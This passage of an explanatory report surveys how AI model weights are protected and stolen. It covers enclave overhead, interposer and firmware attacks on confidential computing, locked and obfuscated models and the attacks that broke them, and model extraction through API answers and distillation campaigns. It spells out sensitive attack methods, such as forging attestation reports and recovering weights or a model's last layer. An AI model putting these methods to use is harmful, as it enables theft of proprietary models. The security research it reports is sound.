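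This protocol controls who gets the key but has no enclave, so an approved requester ends up with an ordinary copy of the model. The record can permit running the model and forbid fine-tuning it, but nothing technical enforces this. The owner therefore has to trust requesters about as much as Meta had to trust the researchers who received LLaMA. The encrypted model and the wrapped keys also stay in public storage permanently, so anyone who steals a requester's private key, even years later, can unlock the model.

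### The cost of confidential computing on GPUs

Owners are more likely to use enclaves that don't slow the model down. Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, measured the effect on speed using a server with eight Nvidia B200 GPUs and an Intel processor. They ran the same jobs with the protection on and off.

| Job | Loss of speed with protection on |
|---|---|
| Answering on one GPU, adapted software | Under 1% |
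| Answering on four GPUs | About 1.5% |
| Answering on eight GPUs | About 3% |
| Answering on eight GPUs, short answers | About 14% |
| Answering on one GPU, unmodified software | 35–39% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |

Calculations run as fast in protected hardware as outside it, but communication is slower because the machine has to encrypt what passes between chips. Each instruction that the processor sends to a GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer. In an artificial test with about 181 instructions per step, sending them one at a time made the job 2.4 times slower. Bundling them reduced the slowdown to 4%.

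Traffic between GPUs causes most of the remaining loss. It is heaviest when the model processes the prompt, so a long answer spreads that loss over more text. The loss was 14% with 256-token answers and about 1% with 2,048-token answers, though single runs varied by about two percentage points.

The company has an interest in reporting low figures, but academic researchers have found similar ones. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025) measured losses of 4–8% on Nvidia's older H100, and these losses shrank as the inputs grew longer and the GPU handled more requests at once. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports the same pattern on the H200.

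These results are strongest for a model that fits in one server. Asad and Grunseid did not measure models spread over several servers, where the protection blocks fast, direct data transfers between a network card and a GPU. They also left out the time needed for attestation and starting the enclave, and did not test whether the protection can withstand an attack.

### Attacks on enclaves in 2025 and 2026

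Several research teams have broken the defenses of protected hardware. Some of their attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module. In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, an attack that uses an interposer to observe encrypted memory traffic on current Intel and AMD servers. SecurityWeek quotes the researchers as saying that the attack also breaks Nvidia's GPU attestation, because the GPU's protection depends on the processor's confidential virtual machine.

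*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes an interposer, built from $159 of parts, that alters what happens in memory instead of only watching it. The processor encrypts its memory but doesn't check that the data it reads back are the latest version. The interposer makes the memory ignore a new entry, so the processor reads the old one as if it were current. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), this was the first attack of its kind to work on the DDR5 memory in today's cloud servers.

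On Intel TDX, the researchers used the device to read a protected virtual machine's memory and to forge attestation reports. A stronger memory-protection setting blocks the memory reading but not the forgery. The forgery is a serious problem for an owner delivering a model, because a dishonest customer could start a virtual machine containing spying software, present a report that describes the approved software, and receive the key.

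Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that its products are not designed to resist physical attacks like these. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) takes the same position and says the company plans no fix.

This exclusion is easier to accept in a cloud than on a customer's premises. A cloud company can guard its buildings and watch its technicians, although De Meulemeester and colleagues point out that a dishonest employee or a tampered delivery could still get an interposer into a server. A customer that keeps the server on its own premises can take as long as it likes to install one. An owner who puts a valuable model there also needs physical safeguards, such as a sealed cabinet, or has to trust the customer.

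In November 2026 researchers published two attacks that need no interposer, Mior and Skyfall. Both let a malicious host get at data inside AMD's confidential virtual machines. The host must control the hypervisor and, for Mior, also the firmware that starts the server. XCA's *Mior* (2026) calls that attack software-only, although it also uses a device such as a graphics card. Mior interferes with how the processor sets up its protections, which lets the host read and change protected memory or forge attestation reports. The researchers read and changed memory in all 1,000 attempts, on one type of processor.

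Skyfall exploits data that a processor leaves in its cache, a small store of recently used values. Researchers used it to recover a disk-encryption key from a test machine. The same method might expose a model's data key.

AMD issued fixes for these two attacks. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that some date from August, and that AMD planned to give server makers further updates in November for Skyfall and December for Mior. Customers have to get the update from the server maker and install it, so some servers probably remain vulnerable. A key broker can help by refusing machines whose attestation reports show old firmware.

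That check is reliable only while the secrets behind the reports stay secret. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software attack that extracts a root secret of the attestation system from EPYC Milan, an older AMD processor. An owner can reduce this risk by refusing to release keys to Milan machines.

A side channel reveals secrets indirectly, such as through timing or the parts of memory a program uses. TDXRay, a research tool, lets a host trace the memory use of Intel's confidential virtual machines in fine detail. The data stay encrypted, but a program whose memory use depends on a secret may reveal it. The researchers also showed their work to AMD, which replied in a document titled *TDXRay* that the techniques were already known and out of scope for its products.

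Another weakness is the connection that carries the key. One machine can produce a genuine report while the connection leads to a different, compromised machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tried seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented this diversion. The flaw affects Private Processing, Meta's system for running AI on WhatsApp messages in enclaves. A key broker that relies on the same kind of connection could check one machine and send the model's key to another.

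### Computing on encrypted values

Enclaves need these defences because the weights are readable inside the chip. Two mathematical techniques avoid this exposure by never decrypting the protected values during the calculation. Either can protect prompts, weights or training data.

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers. For example, it can add an encrypted 3 to an encrypted 4 and get an encrypted 7 without decrypting any of the three numbers. The method suits neural networks fairly well because they consist largely of multiplications and additions. Other functions have to be approximated using these two operations. Each multiplication also uses up some of an encrypted value's limited capacity for further calculation, which the computer has to restore with a slow operation called bootstrapping.

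In a typical system, the customer encrypts the prompt, the owner's server processes the encrypted prompt with unencrypted weights, and the customer decrypts the answer. This could suit a hospital that refuses to send readable patient records to another company. The owner could serve the hospital without installing the model there.

Homomorphic encryption is less convenient for a model that runs on the customer's own hardware. If the owner sends encrypted weights, the model's answers are encrypted too. In a standard scheme, the key that decrypts the answers also decrypts the weights, so the owner must withhold the key and the customer must send every answer back for decryption. Locked models, which give useful results only with a key or an authorised input, avoid this exchange but offer weaker guarantees.

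Secure multiparty computation splits each secret number into shares held by two or more computers. For example, if the computers keep only the last two digits of any sum, they can split 20 into 73 and 47, which add up to 120. Each share on its own looks random. Each computer can add its shares of two secrets alone, but to multiply two secrets, the computers must exchange messages and use random numbers prepared in advance. Comparisons, which neural networks also need, are especially slow.

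*FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) made this method 1.24 to 1.5 times faster than the previous best system of its type. The system normally hides the customer's input and treats the weights as public, although the owner could split the weights too. It assumes that the two computers follow the protocol and that their operators don't combine their shares. *Beyond Latency* (2026) points out that the second assumption is hard to guarantee if one company runs both machines in one building. Placing them far apart makes collusion less likely but slows their messages. In the paper's tests, a round trip took 70 milliseconds between distant sites and 0.02 milliseconds on a local network.

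Recent systems differ in how much of the computation they keep encrypted. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) spreads homomorphic calculations over several GPUs, but its tests on the larger Llama model timed only the reading of the prompt. The system in *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026) also generates the answer under encryption, so the customer can go offline until it is finished. In *CipherGenome* (2026), a hybrid system for a model of genetic sequences, the customer's GPU does part of the work but never stores the 29 gigabytes of expert weights that make up much of the model. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) gives speeds for some older multiparty computation systems.

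| Task | Method | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process a short text with BERT-Base, a small older model | Homomorphic, eight H100s | 4.9 seconds | You and colleagues |
| Read a 128-token prompt with Llama-3-8B | Homomorphic, eight H100s | 25 seconds | You and colleagues |
| Generate one token with GPT-2 small | Homomorphic, one H100 | 544 seconds | Kanpak and Unat |
| Process 1,024 tokens of genetic sequence | Hybrid, two H100s | 6.9 seconds | *CipherGenome* |
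| Generate one token with LLaMA-7B | Multiparty | About 5 minutes | *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* |

GPT-2 small has only 124 million weights. Reading the prompt took another 4,630 seconds, so a 100-token answer would take over 16 hours. In Asad and Grunseid's test, eight newer GPUs inside an enclave ran a model more than 1,800 times as large and generated about 177 tokens a second for a single user.

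The hybrid system is much faster, but it exchanges about 9 megabytes of data per token. For 1,024 tokens that is roughly 9 gigabytes, which would take over a minute to transfer on a 1-gigabit-per-second connection.

Homomorphic encryption is improving quickly. You et al. ran BERT-Base on encrypted text in 24.6 seconds on a single A100, an older Nvidia GPU, compared with 602 seconds reported for an earlier system. The technique may already be practical for short, fixed tasks with small models, such as sorting confidential medical notes, if the customer can wait several seconds for each note. For a chatbot or a large proprietary model, the owner currently has to choose between using an enclave and keeping the model on its own servers.

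## Distributing models that work only with permission

A phone or a car usually can't run a whole model inside an enclave. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports that devices with Arm chips typically give apps around 10 megabytes of secure memory. Even a small language model needs hundreds of megabytes. Without an enclave, encryption stops protecting the weights as soon as the app decrypts them. Some researchers have therefore tried to build protection into the model itself, by making locked models that are of little use without a secret key or an authorised input.

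### Copying models from phones

The review *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026) describes a study that examined more than 200,000 Android apps and extracted 16,500 models. Another team's automated tool, DeMistify, extracted models from 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps and got them working again outside the app. *NeuroDeX* (2025) cites an older finding by Sun and colleagues that 41% of machine learning apps left their models unprotected, and that models could still be extracted from 66% of the apps with some protection.

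Apple's own models are often readable too. Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (*Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, 2026) collected 1,137 model files and components from Apple's operating systems and found unencrypted weights in 368. They also converted 155 compiled models, whose format Apple does not document, into files that ordinary software can load. Most are small models for jobs such as filtering text messages, so Apple might lose little if they were stolen, but a company whose main product is the model in its app has more to lose.

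### Removing the most important weights

AdaLoc, the system that Wang, Ma and colleagues designed, makes a stolen file useless by taking part of it out.

1. For each neuron, the owner adds up the sizes of its weights, ignoring minus signs, and picks the 5% of neurons with the largest totals.
2. The owner copies those neurons' weights into a separate file, the key, and sets them to zero in the model.
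3. The owner distributes the locked model and stores the key somewhere safer, such as a device's enclave.
4. An authorised device puts the missing weights back, and the model works as before.

The key is therefore part of the model and much longer than a password. Without it, an image classifier's accuracy across 100 categories fell from 81.4% to 1.2%, about as good as guessing. The accuracy of a version of BERT that sorted news into four topics fell from 87.2% to 25.3%.

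Earlier locks worked about as well until someone fine-tuned the model for a new task, which tends to restore the accuracy the lock removed. The owner then has to lock the model again and send everyone a new copy. With AdaLoc, the owner trains only the weights in the key and leaves the other 95% unchanged. Customers need only a new key, and the locked file they already have stays useless without one. The table gives the accuracy of one image classifier after its owner retrained it for two new tasks.

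| Lock | CIFAR-10 (10 categories), with key | Without key | CIFAR-100 (100 categories), with key | Without key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvParams | 94.3% | 91.8% | 87.4% | 87.0% |
| NNSplitter | 94.3% | 93.4% | 87.4% | 86.2% |
| CoreLocker | 94.3% | 80.1% | 87.4% | 76.3% |
| AdaLoc | 91.3% | 10.0% | 88.9% | 1.0% |

The comparison is a little unfair to the three older locks, because their designers did not build them for retraining. But owners do retrain their models, so the problem matters in practice.

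Training only the key sometimes reduces accuracy. On a test of judging the mood of tweets, the language model DeBERTa scored 66.2% this way and 74.5% with ordinary fine-tuning. On QNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if a sentence contains the answer to a question, BERT scored about the same with both methods, but only 61–63%. In *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) got 90% from a similar BERT model on the same test, so the similar scores may only show that neither method had trained the model properly.

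Wang, Ma and colleagues also prove that removing the key lowers an upper limit on how much the model's output can vary. The proof guarantees a reduction of only 5% per layer, so after 12 layers the limit could still be about 54% of its original value (0.95<sup>12</sup>). This falls far short of guaranteeing that the model will guess at random without the key, so the case for AdaLoc depends on the experiments.

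AdaLoc tests only one attack, in which a thief fine-tunes the locked model with up to 20% as much data as the owner had. Accuracy recovered to at most 26.6% on CIFAR-10 and 6.1% on CIFAR-100. For distillation and other attacks, AdaLoc relies on earlier analysis of CoreLocker. It also does not consider a thief who exploits how it chooses its key. The zeros in the locked file reveal which weights are missing. If the owner had fine-tuned a whole public model before locking it, a thief might fill the gaps with the public model's values. An owner could avoid this by confining all private training to the key, because the locked file would then contain only public weights.

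AdaLoc also does not protect the model from an authorised customer who can read the key. If the device puts the missing weights back in ordinary memory, the customer can copy the complete model. The enclave therefore has to both store the key and run the calculations that use it.

### Checking each input for a hidden code

An owner can limit how many questions a model answers on the owner's servers but not on a device at a customer's premises, so an attacker there can collect enough answers to train a copy. *LymphNode* (Pei, Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes making the model give bad answers to anyone without authorisation.

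The owner first finds the channels, or groups of values inside the network, where a disturbance does the most harm, then computes a fixed pattern of noise for them and builds it into the model. The model adds this noise for every image unless the image contains a hidden code. To check for the code, the model takes 32 values from its first layer and compares the sixth binary digit after the point in each with a secret key. If all 32 digits match, the model cancels the noise. An authorised user's software adjusts each image so that the digits match the key, and the changes are too small to see.

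With noise in 60% of the channels, a small image classifier had 94.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for authorised users and 13.6% for everyone else. With noise in only 20%, unauthorised users still got 88.6% accuracy. The owner needs 50 to 100 images to compute the noise, and these don't have to come from the original training data. The check added about a millisecond per image, reduced the number of images the model could process per second by 15%, and used 17% more memory.

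Pei and colleagues tested several attacks. A copy trained on 50,000 of the unprotected model's answers reached 85.2% accuracy, while one trained on the protected model's answers reached 15.3%. When an attacker tried to reconstruct faces from a model's training data, protection reduced the share of reconstructions that matched the right person from 82.7% to 4.2%. Attackers who had 500 pairs of images with and without the code could not learn to forge it.

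An attacker who fine-tuned the locked model on 10% of the training data did better, raising its accuracy to 52.5%. That is well below the original model's accuracy, but a model this accurate is still worth stealing for some purposes.

The code is also short, at 32 digits, and a random image has about one chance in 4.3 billion of matching it. The protected model processed 5,875 images per second on a laptop, and at that rate an attacker would need about eight and a half days on average to find a match. One match unlocks only one image, which is little use by itself. But the 32 values depend on small areas of the picture, so copying those areas into other images might unlock them too. Pei and colleagues do not report testing this.

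The larger problem is that LymphNode assumes an attacker can only send images and read answers. Anyone who can edit the model can find the noise and remove it. Such edits are practical on a device the attacker controls. Agyemang and colleagues changed 16 bytes in one of Apple's models on a virtual iPhone with its protections disabled, and this reversed the model's prediction for seven of eight test inputs. LymphNode therefore suits a sealed device run by an operator the owner trusts, but it offers little protection on a server the customer administers.

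Ordinary image processing can also lock out authorised users. After fairly strong JPEG compression, the model accepted only 85.6% of authorised images, even when the software had adjusted each one 50 times to withstand compression. Rounding a model's numbers to eight bits, as developers often do to fit the model on a phone, may destroy the code.

### Publishing transformed weights

An owner may want potential customers to try a language model on their private data before they pay for it. Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2024) designed TaylorMLP for this purpose in *Taylor Unswift*. The version the owner releases gives nearly the same answers as the original but runs several times slower, so a customer who wants to use it heavily still has to ask for the original weights.

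Part of each layer in a language model passes numbers through a curve called the activation function and multiplies the results by weights. For a single number z, the calculation is w × Act(z + b), where w and b are values the model learned. TaylorMLP replaces this with a Taylor series, which approximates a curve near a chosen point z<sub>0</sub> as a sum of powers:

w × Act(z + b) ≈ Θ<sub>0</sub> + Θ<sub>1</sub>(z − z<sub>0</sub>) + Θ<sub>2</sub>(z − z<sub>0</sub>)<sup>2</sup> + …

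Each coefficient Θ<sub>n</sub> equals w times the curve's nth derivative at z<sub>0</sub> + b, divided by n factorial. The owner publishes the coefficients and z<sub>0</sub> but keeps w and b secret. Adding terms makes the model more accurate but slower.

| Model | Highest power used | Average score, original | Average score, TaylorMLP | Time per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 4 | 44.0% | 44.0% | 4.3 times longer |
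| Mistral-7B | 8 | 46.1% | 46.0% | 8.7 times longer |
| Phi-2 | 8 | 38.8% | 38.6% | 3.9 times longer |

To test the protection, Wang, Chuang and colleagues replaced the secret weights with random numbers and tried to relearn them. Fine-tuning Mistral-7B on the test subjects gave an average score of only 7.8%. Distilling Llama-3-8B produced a model that predicted text very badly and answered one question by repeating a single meaningless word. But neither attack used the published coefficients, which are the most useful evidence available to a thief.

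Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes*, calculated the weights directly from the coefficients. Each coefficient gives an equation in the same two unknowns, w and b, and dividing one equation by another cancels w.

Suppose that the activation function squares its input, and that w is 3 and z<sub>0</sub> + b is 4. The owner publishes Θ<sub>0</sub> = 3 × 4<sup>2</sup> = 48 and Θ<sub>1</sub> = 3 × 2 × 4 = 24. For this function, Θ<sub>0</sub> ÷ Θ<sub>1</sub> is always half of z<sub>0</sub> + b. The thief divides 48 by 24 to get 2, and can then work out that z<sub>0</sub> + b is 4 and w is 48 ÷ 4<sup>2</sup> = 3. Real activation functions are more complicated, but a computer can solve the equations numerically.

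The attack recovered at least 99.7% of the hidden weights in each of six models to within 1% of their true values. Attacking the largest, Llama-2-13B, took under ten minutes on an ordinary processor and cost about 22 cents.

### Defining secure weight release

TaylorMLP's designers had called it infeasible to reconstruct the weights, but they had not proved this or specified what an attacker could do. Yang and colleagues wanted future designers to make claims that others could check. They borrowed a method from cryptography, in which a definition of security describes a game between the owner and an attacker. A scheme is secure if no attacker with realistic computing power has more than a negligible chance of winning. The released model must also give the same answers as the original. They define three main games:

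- **Weight recovery:** The attacker gets the released model and tries to produce weights very close to the originals.
- **Efficient inference:** The attacker gets the released model and an input, and tries to find the right answer with less computation than the released model needs.
- **Indistinguishability:** The attacker gets two original models trained on the same data and a release made from one of them, and has to tell which one it came from. Here the scheme is secure if the attacker can do no better than toss a coin.

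Preventing weight recovery is the weakest of these goals, because a thief can still steal the model by obtaining different weights that give the same answers. TaylorMLP does not achieve even this goal, and Yang and colleagues conclude that it therefore fails the other two as well.

For efficient inference, their proof assumes that recovering the weights and running the original model takes less time in total than one slow run of the released model. An attack that takes minutes doesn't strictly meet this assumption, but a thief has to recover the weights only once. At its slowest tested setting, TaylorMLP added about 0.29 seconds per token to Llama-3-8B, so a thief would make up the time spent on a five-minute recovery after roughly a thousand tokens.

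The indistinguishability game may be too strict for any useful scheme to satisfy. Since the released model has to give the same outputs as its original, an attacker could run all three models on the same input and see which original's output matches the released model's. The attack fails only if the two originals give the same output or the attacker lacks the resources to run them.

Even imperfect definitions would have helped TaylorMLP's designers. To prove that nobody could recover the weights, they would have had to work out what the coefficients reveal, and would probably have noticed that there were more equations than unknowns. Yang and colleagues recommend proving the scheme secure and seriously trying to break it before release.

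### Sharing the work with a small enclave

Other designs run part of the calculation in a device's enclave and the heavy multiplication on an unprotected GPU. The enclave first disguises the weights, for example by shuffling the columns of a weight matrix or multiplying each column by a secret number. It then reverses the effect of the disguise on the GPU's results.

The disguise has to be simple, because undoing a complex one would take as long as the original calculation. Zhou and colleagues showed that this simplicity makes several published schemes easy to break. If the enclave multiplies a column containing 2, 4 and 6 by 5, the GPU receives 10, 20 and 30, which are in the same proportions. Many owners build their models by fine-tuning a public one, which changes the proportions within each column only slightly. An attacker can match the disguised columns to the public model's columns,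 undo most of the disguise, and correct the remaining errors with a little training.

Against six disguises, the copies averaged between 90.0% and 90.6% accuracy, compared with 91.1% for an attacker with the undisguised weights and 62.5% for one who only fine-tuned the public model. One disguise came from NNSplitter, which AdaLoc's designers had used for comparison. The largest model tested had 1.5 billion weights. The attack also needs a public model that the protected one was built from, so the results provide little evidence about models trained from scratch.

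ArrowCloak, one of the six, was a response to an earlier attack. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) described a way to break ArrowCloak in August, a month before Zhou's paper. Larger models have been vulnerable to a different mistake, because some systems reuse precomputed secrets to save time. Saini, Jiang and Liu exploited this in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026). They recovered the secrets of one layer of an 8-billion-weight Llama model in about six minutes and showed that the attack scales to models with 405 billion weights.

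Zhou and colleagues propose a stronger disguise that mixes both rows and columns. Their attack on it did no better on average than fine-tuning the public model. However, they did not adapt the attack to it, and they do not claim that it will resist every attack. The disguise is also slow. In their prototype, one of BERT's 12 blocks took about 900 milliseconds, of which the GPU's calculations took only five.

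### Watermarks and fingerprints

An owner who can't prevent copying may still be able to prove it with a watermark, like the one in Mistral's leaked model, or a fingerprint, a distinctive trait the model already has. Some watermarks are patterns in the weights, so the owner needs the suspect model's file to check for them. Others are unusual answers to secret prompts, which the owner can check through a chat window. If a suspect model gives the expected unusual answer to 95 of 100 secret prompts, the match is unlikely to be a coincidence.

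The owner has to find a stolen copy before checking it for a watermark, and may never find one that a thief uses only in private. If every customer's copy has the same watermark, it shows whose model leaked but not who leaked it. *THEMIS* (2025) presents a way to watermark models already on people's devices.

Fine-tuning changes the weights and may weaken a mark. Yang and colleagues reviewed several recent methods for language models, including the fingerprinting method ProFLingo and the Double-I watermark. They report that these marks survive ordinary fine-tuning in experiments but have no strong guarantees against an attacker who adapts to remove them. A court case would probably involve such an attacker, since a thief who expects a watermark has good reason to try to remove it.

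Distillation is a harder test for a watermark because the new model has its own weights, so a pattern in the old weights does not carry over. A watermark in the model's answers can still reach the copy. Pei and colleagues describe one such method, DynaMarks, which subtly varies the probabilities a model gives. A copy trained on those probabilities picks up the watermark and still works normally.

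Fingerprinting can also help thieves. In the attack by Zhou and colleagues, the attacker uses it to identify the public model behind a proprietary one.

### Small models and large ones

AdaLoc looks most practical for small classifiers. BERT-Base has 110 million weights, so a 5% key at two bytes per weight takes up 11 megabytes, about as much as a typical Arm enclave holds. For a language model with 8 billion weights, the key would take up 800 megabytes. A smaller key might not be enough, since keys of 1–4% gave worse results on harder image tasks. Wang, Ma and colleagues tested only classifiers and warn that the abilities of models that generate text may be spread more evenly across the weights.

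LymphNode has been tested only on images. Its hidden code depends on changes too small to see, and it is not obvious how to make such changes to a sentence, where even one changed letter is visible.

TaylorMLP and the shared-enclave schemes have been tried on language models, and attackers have recovered weights or secrets from several of them. No locked design covered here has both run a large language model and withstood a determined attempt to break it. An owner who wants to put such a model on a customer's server would do better to pay for a full enclave with physical safeguards. A lock makes more sense for a model such as a factory camera's defect detector, if breaking the lock would cost a competitor more than training a similar model.

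## Copying a model through its answers

Even if an owner keeps a model's weights on its own servers, each answer it sends to customers contains a little information about the weights. Model extraction means collecting enough answers to recover the weights or to build a close copy of the model's behaviour. A customer can calculate every weight of a very simple model this way. Researchers have calculated only a small part of a large language model's weights, but competitors can train their own models on its answers.

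### Calculating the weights of a simple model

Logistic regression is one of the simplest machine learning models. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability. With two inputs, x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub>, the calculation is:

t = w<sub>1</sub>x<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>x<sub>2</sub> + b

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−t</sup>)

A customer who sees the probability p can reverse the second step, because t = ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). Each answer then gives a simple equation in three unknowns (w<sub>1</sub>, w<sub>2</sub> and b), so three answers are enough to find them all.

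Suppose a bank's model uses a person's income and debts to estimate the chance that they will repay a loan. A customer sends three made-up applicants:

| Income, debts | Probability returned | t | What the customer learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 26.9% | −1 | b = −1 |
| 1, 0 | 73.1% | 1 | w<sub>1</sub> = 2 |
| 0, 1 | 1.8% | −4 | w<sub>2</sub> = −3 |

The customer can now work out the bank's answer for anyone. For an income of 2 and debts of 1, t is 4 − 3 − 1 = 0, which gives a probability of 50%.

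A model with d inputs has d weights and one constant, so copying it takes d + 1 answers, provided that no input is a combination of the others. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, tried this on several models and needed 41 queries on average, which would have cost less than ten cents at Google's prices. The number of queries doesn't depend on the amount of training data, so a few dozen could be enough to copy a model trained on millions of records.

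They also copied a small neural network with 2,225 weights. The equations for its weights can't be solved directly, so they had a computer search for weights that would reproduce the network's answers. After 11,125 queries, the copy agreed with the original on 99.96% of test inputs.

### Recovering the last layer of a language model

This method doesn't work on a large language model, whose answers depend on billions of weights in many layers. But Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, found a way to calculate the last layer.

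Before it picks the next token, a language model gives a score to every token in its vocabulary. It calculates these scores from a much shorter list of numbers called the hidden state, whose length is the model's hidden width. The last layer is a matrix W that turns the hidden state into scores:

scores = W × hidden state

In the smallest version of LLaMA, 4,096 hidden numbers determine 32,000 scores, so the scores can't vary freely. Consider a tiny model with a hidden width of 2 and a vocabulary of four tokens. Three prompts might produce these scores:

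- 1, 1, 2, 1
- 2, 1, 3, 3
- 3, 2, 5, 4

The third list is the sum of the first two. Any further list would also be a combination of them, such as three times the first minus the second. An attacker who keeps sending prompts never finds a third independent list, and so learns that the hidden width is 2. In mathematical terms, the matrix of all the answers has rank 2.

With a real model, the attacker collects a few thousand lists and uses a computer to count how many are independent. Rounding errors make the count slightly inexact, so the computer looks for the point where additional patterns suddenly become negligible. For Pythia 1.4B, an open model with a hidden width of 2,048, the method gave 2,047.

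The same calculation reveals the last layer, but only up to a linear transformation. Doubling every number in W and halving every number in the hidden state would leave the scores unchanged, so the attacker can't tell from them which version the owner has. The attacker gets W multiplied by some unknown square matrix, which can mix the columns as well as rescale them.

Commercial APIs did not return all the scores. OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities, which are closely related to scores, for only the five most likely tokens. But it let customers add a bias to chosen tokens, for example to make the model avoid a word. Carlini and colleagues used the bias to push four tokens at a time into the top five, compared each with the same reference token, and repeated this until they had covered the vocabulary.

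OpenAI gave them permission to test five of its models and confirmed that they had found the right width each time.

| OpenAI model | Hidden width | Cost to find the width | Cost to recover the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

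The researchers withheld two of the widths at OpenAI's request, and deleted the data they had collected. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive.

The attack recovered only the last layer, which in the smallest LLaMA has about 131 million weights, roughly 2% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to a second layer, and no immediate practical use for the layer they recovered. But the width does give competitors a clue to the size of the whole model, which companies often keep secret.

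### Training a competitor on the answers

Distillation trains a new model, called the student, on the original model's answers, without finding the original's weights. The student may have very different weights and make different mistakes, but a competitor only needs it to be good at the same tasks.

Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but distilling another company's model usually breaks that company's terms of service. Answers are most useful for copying when they include a reasoning trace, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering, because the student model can then learn how to reach the answer as well as the answer itself.

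On February 23, 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese laboratories of copying Claude through its answers. According to Anthropic, the laboratories used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges.

| Laboratory | Exchanges | Abilities it wanted | Evidence Anthropic described |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, censored replies to political questions | Synchronised accounts, shared payment methods, request data that led to specific researchers |
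| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Using tools and computers, coding, data analysis, vision | Request data that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and using tools | Request data, infrastructure, timing that matched its public product plans |

DeepSeek's campaign was by far the smallest, but some of its requests could have been especially useful for training. DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, which produced reasoning traces. It also had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme. Those grades can serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and is trained to favor the ones that score well.

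Anthropic discovered MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new version of Claude during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that version within 24 hours.

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the laboratories used proxy services that resell access. These services spread requests over many accounts on Anthropic's API and other companies' cloud platforms, and replace any account that Anthropic bans. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers.

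Anthropic said it had "high confidence" in each attribution. It relied on network addresses, data attached to requests and signs of shared infrastructure. In some cases, other companies had seen the same activity. Anthropic described this evidence but didn't publish the records, so outsiders can't check it. It also had a political interest in the result, because it used the disclosure to argue for tighter export controls on chips.

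### Later accusations

In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude since April (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). OpenAI and Google have reported similar attempts by Chinese laboratories to copy their models, according to The Decoder.

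The numbers in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), from September, are much larger.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

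These totals don't directly measure how much training data each company got. Zhipu, for example, used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected.

Anthropic also says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers, and saved exchanges for training. It says some of those customers sent confidential material, including working passwords for a Russian government database.

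The US government made its own accusation on September 8, when the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.AI and StepFun had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They called distillation the core of the companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement".

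Parts of the advisory are hard to reconcile with the public record. It says DeepSeek copied other models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The models it lists include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but the advisory doesn't explain this. It also lists gpt-oss-20b among the models it says Moonshot copied, although OpenAI had published that model's weights for anyone to use.

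### The responses from China

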